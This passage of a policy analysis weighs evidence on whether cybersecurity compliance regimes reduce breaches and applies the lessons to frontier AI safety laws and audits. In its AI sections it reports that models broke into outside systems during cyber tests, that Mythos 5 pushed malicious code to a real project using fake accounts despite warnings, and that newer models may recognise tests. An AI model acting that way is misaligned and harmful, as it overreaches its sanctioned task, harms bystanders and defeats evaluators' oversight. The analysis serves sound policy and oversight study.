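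The researchers used a growth mixture model, a statistical method that sorts hospitals into groups by how their likelihood of a breach changes over time, and treated hospitals' characteristics as signs of which group they belonged to. They did not visit hospitals to check whether security measures were in use. Smaller, older, for-profit and faith-based hospitals tended to be symbolic adopters, while teaching hospitals were the only type that were routinely substantive adopters, according to Healthcare IT Today's *What?* (2018).

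"Symbolic" is the researchers' interpretation of a statistical pattern. A small hospital might get little from its security software because it has only two technicians, not because it bought the software for show. It would then need more staff, and stricter inspection would not help.

Hospitals that adopted security measures symbolically had fewer breaches in the short term than those that adopted them substantively, according to the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018). The 2018 article attributes this to hospitals' early struggles to integrate security into everyday work. Substantive adopters may also have recorded more breaches because they were better at detecting them. A regulator that evaluated the hospitals after only a year could conclude that the symbolic adopters had done better.

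### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The most quoted figure in favour of certification is that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, the UK scheme of basic safeguards, are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim than those without a certificate. The NCSC reports this figure and attributes it to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification. In a speech published as the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said of the scheme's effect on security, "we can now prove that it does."

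The figure does not prove it, because organisations choose whether to certify. Just over 31,000 of the more than five million organisations that could have held a certificate did so in February 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. This 0.6% probably includes an unusually large share of careful organisations.

Selection of this kind would have to be extreme to explain the whole 92% gap, with careless firms at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. But the gap may also partly reflect how organisations came to be insured. Certified organisations can get cover without asking for it, and some may forget they have it or not bother to claim. Organisations without a certificate had to decide to buy insurance, and those that expected trouble had the most reason to.

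The estimate has also changed. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the independent evaluation of the scheme, cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024). The evaluation also asked for the opinions of users, who had already paid for the certificate. About 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and 69% thought it had made them more competitive.

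The government could measure how much certification itself reduces claims by offering it free to firms chosen at random. It would then compare claims, under identical insurance, between all the firms offered certification, including those that declined, and all the firms not offered it. If half accepted, and certification halved a yearly claim rate of 4%, the rate in the group offered it would fall to 3%. Detecting that difference would take about 5,300 firms in each group, by the standard sample-size formula. The scheme already certifies several times that many.

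### Claims data on individual controls

Insurers also compare claims between customers with and without a particular control, such as two-step login or offline backups. Their data have an advantage over lists of breaches because insurers also know which controls their claim-free customers have. Woods and Seymour's ranking of controls drew partly on such industry reports.

Firms that have one security control tend to have others, which makes it hard to tell which one is working. Suppose backups cut a firm's chance of a claim from 4% to 2%, while staff training does nothing. If 80% of firms with training also have backups, compared with 30% of firms without training, the claim rate is 2.4% for firms with training and 3.4% for those without. Training would appear to prevent 29% of claims, and a regulator who trusted the comparison would make it compulsory for no benefit.

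An insurer can reduce this problem by comparing firms that have the same backups and differ only in training, but it cannot account for things it doesn't record, such as whether anybody tests the backups. Insurers also turn some applicants away, which can skew their claims data. If an insurer accepts firms without two-step login only when the rest of their security is excellent, two-step login will look less useful in the data than it is.

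### Forecasting breaches from outside

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested how well they could forecast an organisation's breaches without its cooperation. They collected 258 features that anyone can measure from outside, including signs of misconfigured systems, and compared them with reported incidents.

A forecast can be useful without showing what causes breaches. For example, a badly configured mail server might be a sign of a neglected network even if no intruder ever gets in through it. But some of the predictive power may come from size, as it did with web-hosting companies.

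Even an accurate forecast would mostly flag organisations that will not have a breach. Suppose 2% of 10,000 organisations will have one this year, and a forecast correctly flags 80% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 1,140 organisations, of which 160, or 14%, have a breach. The forecast would be a poor basis for fines but a good way to decide which organisations to inspect first, because the flagged group has seven times the average risk. Organisations might respond by fixing only what outsiders can see, which would gradually make the forecast less informative.

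### How the findings rank

The studies of notification laws and identity theft have the strongest design, because legislators rather than firms decided when each law began and the outcome measured is close to real harm. Based on these studies, the laws probably reduced identity theft modestly at first. The evidence that the reduction lasted is much weaker, as is the evidence for the effects of individual provisions.

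Miller and Tucker's study ranks next. It handles selection better than the other hospital studies, but it uses publicised data losses, a less direct measure of harm than identity theft. The studies of notification laws and breach counts rank slightly lower because the laws changed how many breaches became public and because their results conflict.

The studies by Angst and colleagues and by Kwon and Johnson are weaker evidence of cause than these. They followed real organisations over several years, but the organisations chose their own security measures. They concluded that how organisations implement security measures matters more than whether they buy them, which is plausible and similar to what Woods and Seymour concluded in their review. The claims comparisons for Cyber Essentials and for individual controls are weaker still, though insurers can use them to set prices. Liu and colleagues'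 work is not ranked here because it concerns prediction.

None of these studies tests whether FISMA, PCI DSS, CISA's directives or the Cyber Assessment Framework reduced breaches. None compares the harm that followed under hired and independent assessors, or under narrow mandates and broad programmes. The hospital data end in 2013 at the latest, before ransomware became a major threat to hospitals, so they cannot show which controls keep a hospital running during a ransomware attack.

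## What this means for AI safety obligations

Developers of the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, now face compliance regimes. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules are mostly process requirements and are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. Many of the requirements closely resemble those in cybersecurity, so some of their likely weaknesses are predictable.

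### What the laws require

*California SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The California Legislature concedes in the act's findings that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care".

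California's SB 53 also covers models that developers use internally before releasing them to the public. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Early proposals in California and New York included third-party audits. California dropped them, according to the law firm Steptoe, and so did New York, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included them in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

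The EU's AI Act sets legal duties, and the July 2025 code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter is more specific than the American laws. It requires developers to examine four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable.

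| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | Much the same | Much the same, plus an annual audit | Assess four named risks and keep them acceptable; report serious incidents |
| Evidence | Framework, model reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Framework and model reports | Framework, model reports and a redacted audit report | Framework and model reports sent to the EU's AI Office |
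| Assessor | No outside assessor required | State office, no outside assessor required | Outside auditor hired by the developer | AI Office, with outside evaluators for many models |
| Consequence | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
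| Revision | State technology department recommends changes to definitions each year | State office can write rules | Developers update their frameworks each year | AI Office oversees reviews of the code |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion. The EU could fine the second company $1.5 billion. Still, being found in violation might embarrass a developer or alarm its investors, and fines for several violations could add up.

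### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

An AI developer's safety framework resembles the security plan a US agency writes under FISMA, but the developer has more freedom. An agency starts from NIST's list of controls and has to justify departures from it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an early version of SB 53 did "not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The final law lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to be.

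Holding developers to their own promises rewards vague ones. If one developer promises not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with making a biological weapon, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" for such a model, the second promise is much harder to break. Illinois's auditors will not necessarily correct this because, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, they check compliance with the developer's own framework.

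California's law requires a developer to follow its framework as well as publish it, whereas Massachusetts doesn't require companies to carry out the plans they write for using fewer toxic chemicals. If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like the False Claims Act, these clauses should encourage honesty, but an honest developer can still have a weak framework.

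A safeguard can also stop working unnoticed under a good framework. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and readers of its published documents could not have noticed it either, just as Target's certificate could not show whether its defences were still working in November.

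Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, according to the same commentary. That length alone is little evidence that paperwork is displacing safety work, since the State Department's old security documents averaged more than 600 pages per system. How much safety work the report displaces depends on who writes it and what they would otherwise do. If researchers who could be testing models spend months rewriting the same material for four governments, they will repeat the states' experience with federal data rules. California and New York can reduce the duplication by accepting a federal standard for incident reports in place of their own.

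### Incidents that nobody notices or has to report

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, and Illinois requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties resemble breach notification, except that the reports go to officials rather than the people affected. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and publishes only an anonymised annual summary. This confidentiality protects candid reporting but removes much of the embarrassment that supporters of breach-notification laws hoped would improve security.

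The deadlines start when the developer learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that this search missed. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

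The fourth case came to light because of an outside evaluator's request and the developer's willingness to search again. A 72-hour deadline would not have revealed it any sooner. A regulator that punished developers for the number of incidents they reported would discourage such searches.

California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by stolen model files or loss of control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. A model breaking into a stranger's server without hurting anyone probably would not qualify. Yet near misses are the main evidence available while catastrophes are rare or absent. The EU code is broader in one respect, because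 it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

### What METR could check and what it could publish

An AI auditor hired by the developer is in much the same position as a PCI DSS assessor hired by a merchant. Illinois bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft. That should exclude an auditor who owns the developer's shares, but the developer still chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. The small number of developers makes this conflict of interest worse, because an auditor with five equal clients loses 20% of its income when one leaves, compared with 1% for an assessor with a hundred.

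METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that an evaluator can depend on the company it evaluates even when it isn't paid. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because models that help build their successors could leave less time to notice and correct problems.

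In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed more uncertainty in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

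Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. A trivial difference, such as that between 1.97 and 2 times the earlier rate, can therefore determine whether the threshold is met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November, the same week that METR published its review, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

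A prosecutor would struggle to show that the August wording was false, because the true figure was so uncertain. But the public version was more confident than the private one, and only an assessor who had read both could know that. This is a good argument for outside review and for letting the reviewer see the evidence behind a company's summary.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust that METR read this evidence correctly. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for data. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the material could help other developers go faster. That may be true, and releasing the material could even worsen the risk that METR was studying.

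The terms had at least improved since an October review of another part of the same risk report, when Anthropic had the right to veto publication, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic made no redactions, but an evaluator has a reason to be tactful if its host can veto the report or decline to invite the evaluator back. By November, METR could say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material.

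CBEST, the UK scheme of simulated attacks on banks, handles secrecy better. The public sees little, but a regulator receives the results and tracks the repairs. AI laws could require the full audit report to go to an official with the expertise to question it. California requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the documents they publish, and to keep the unredacted versions for five years. In Illinois, the audit results go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, who will need AI specialists to make use of them.

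### When a model may recognise the test

AI auditors also have a problem that PCI DSS assessors don't, because the system they test may behave differently if it detects the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran into this problem after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity challenge, it had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test had live internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

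In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers then replayed the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 said when asked that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

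Asking a model what it would do is therefore about as reliable as asking a company whether it follows its security policy. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked despite saying, when asked directly, that attacking would cause real harm.

The institute also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, in 0.3% and 0%. These figures may overstate the progress, because the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to remark in their reasoning that they might be in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 made such remarks in 2% of runs.

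Suppose a new model breaks the rules in 20% of runs when it doesn't suspect it is being tested, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs but in only 10% of real tasks, evaluators will record a rate of 1% while the real rate is 18%. An older model that never suspects a test and breaks the rules in 10% of runs will look ten times worse than the new one, although it is safer.

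The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how large the effect is. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether better training or greater awareness explained the improvement. Anthropic and the institute disagreed about it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that awareness of evaluation may be more common than it believes.

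GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty. In 89% of runs it stated that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it concluded that nobody would get hurt. The institute recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even then, which seems right, since Mythos 5 also called a real target simulated. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one, as in CBEST.

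CBEST keeps most of a bank's staff from knowing about the test. An AI evaluator can try to hide a test from a model by making it look like ordinary work, but more capable models may recognize it as a test. Monitoring what models do in real use avoids this problem if the monitors work. The institute warns that a model's plausible but invalid reasons for its actions can mislead monitors too.

### Where the comparison with cybersecurity breaks down

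Cybersecurity researchers lack good data on breaches, and AI researchers have far less data to work with. The earlier example needed about 2,300 organisations in each group for a year to detect a drop in risk from 2% to 1%. If a rule applied to only ten AI developers, the same comparison would take 230 years under the old version and another 230 under the new one, and the technology would be replaced long before it finished.

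Having few developers also makes supervision easier, because a regulator could place skilled staff inside ten AI companies but can't examine every shop that takes card payments. Evaluators can also rerun a test on a model as often as they like, while no one can rerun an attack on a hospital. The nine failures in 43 runs imply a failure rate of 21%, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 35%. A thousand runs would narrow that range to about 2.5 percentage points on either side of the estimate. But more runs don't help if the model behaves differently outside the test.

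Measures of AI acceleration are also unsettled. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other reasonable methods gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have given its faster researchers more computing power for experiments. Whether a company exceeded a fixed legal limit on acceleration would depend heavily on choices like these.

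Tests also become less informative as models improve. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had done so well on its tests of research ability that the tests could no longer show how close the models were to automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's judgement of the risk rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not find adequate. If a law had required those tests, developers would have kept running them long after they stopped being informative.

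An annual audit also goes out of date faster in AI than it did at Target. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. A developer may have replaced the models an auditor certified in January by that summer.

The largest difference from cybersecurity is that AI has no agreed list of proven fixes. CISA can order agencies to install a patch because the supplier has shown that the patch closes a particular flaw, and the KEV catalog lists the flaws that attackers use. No comparable patch exists yet for deception in AI models, so nobody can order a developer to install one. The institute could not establish which change, if any, had made the newer models safer.

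### Model weights and test networks

These difficulties don't apply to model theft. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights are files on computers, so protecting them is ordinary cybersecurity. A stolen password can expose them, just as one exposed the files at the Office of Personnel Management.

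California requires a framework to describe how the developer secures unreleased weights, and Illinois's frameworks must also cover cybersecurity, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The EU code goes further, calling for multi-factor login, a register of every device that stores the weights, and alerts if somebody copies them to an unapproved machine.

Lawmakers could turn several of these controls into narrow mandates, requiring developers to patch any flaw in the KEV catalog within three days on machines that can reach the weights, use a hardware key for every login to those machines, and keep a complete list of copies of the weights. An assessor could check all of this without settling any question about AI. CBEST-style attacks on live systems would then show whether the controls work together. The rules would serve no purpose for models whose weights the developer publishes.

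Basic measures such as fixing known flaws will not stop every attempt to steal a model's weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report, described 38 ways to steal or misuse weights. It concluded that developers could not yet withstand the most capable states and would need government help to do so. But developers that leave known flaws unfixed are exposed to much weaker attackers too.

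The 2026 incidents suggest another narrow rule. Anthropic's four cases happened because a misconfiguration connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The UK institute had deliberately left its test connected, which was its standard practice at the time. A rule could require developers and evaluators to block outside connections during dangerous tests and to confirm the block before each run. This would probably have prevented all of these incidents, though it would not make any model better behaved. For tests that need the internet, the rule could instead require live monitoring and a named person's approval.

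### Process duties now, outside audits, or waiting

Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by whether they require particular means, plans or results. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Crum favor requiring plans for AI. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed prescriptions, so regulators should make companies manage their own risks under human oversight. Developers know their models best, and regulators don't yet know what to prescribe. The weakness of this approach, which Coglianese and Lazer identified in 2003, is that companies may not want to pay for safety, and AI developers who fear losing a race have a strong reason not to.

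Brundage and colleagues, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argue that publishing documents isn't enough on its own, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that outside auditors with deep access to private information verify developers' claims and judge their practices against standards. Four assurance levels would indicate how much an audit could establish, from a time-limited review of particular systems to continuous checking that could catch a developer trying to deceive the auditor.

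The levels address a defect of PCI DSS certificates, which looked the same whether the assessor was strict or lenient. The METR case also supports the argument, since nobody relying on the public report could have found the discrepancy. But access doesn't make an immature measure accurate. METR had more information than any other outsider, and its staff still did not all agree on the rate of acceleration. A pass-or-fail audit would have hidden that uncertainty.

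The case for waiting came up in the debate over California's law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, objecting that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose report led to the law, SB 53. Waiting has some merit, because a poor test can create false confidence and a rule is hard to remove once companies have built departments around it. The two hospital studies of security spending also suggest that people may install a required safeguard carelessly.

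Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from collecting it, since developers hold much of the information. They favour rules designed to produce evidence. The history of FISMA supports them on this point. Two decades after it began, researchers still can't say whether it reduced breaches, largely because nobody set out to collect comparable data from the start.

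The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for fixed thresholds and pass marks, and much weaker for disclosure, access for evaluators, or protection of weights. Reporting near misses takes little effort and would supply the missing history. Audits fall in between, and it makes sense to start them now as long as auditors report what they tested, what they could not see, and how uncertain they are.

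Illinois has until January 2028 to find out how consistently auditors reach the same findings. In 2027, it could ask two teams to examine the same developer without seeing each other's findings, then compare the results. If the teams agree on whether the model weights are secure but not on whether the model is safe, the state could enforce findings about weight security with fines and treat findings about model safety as advice.
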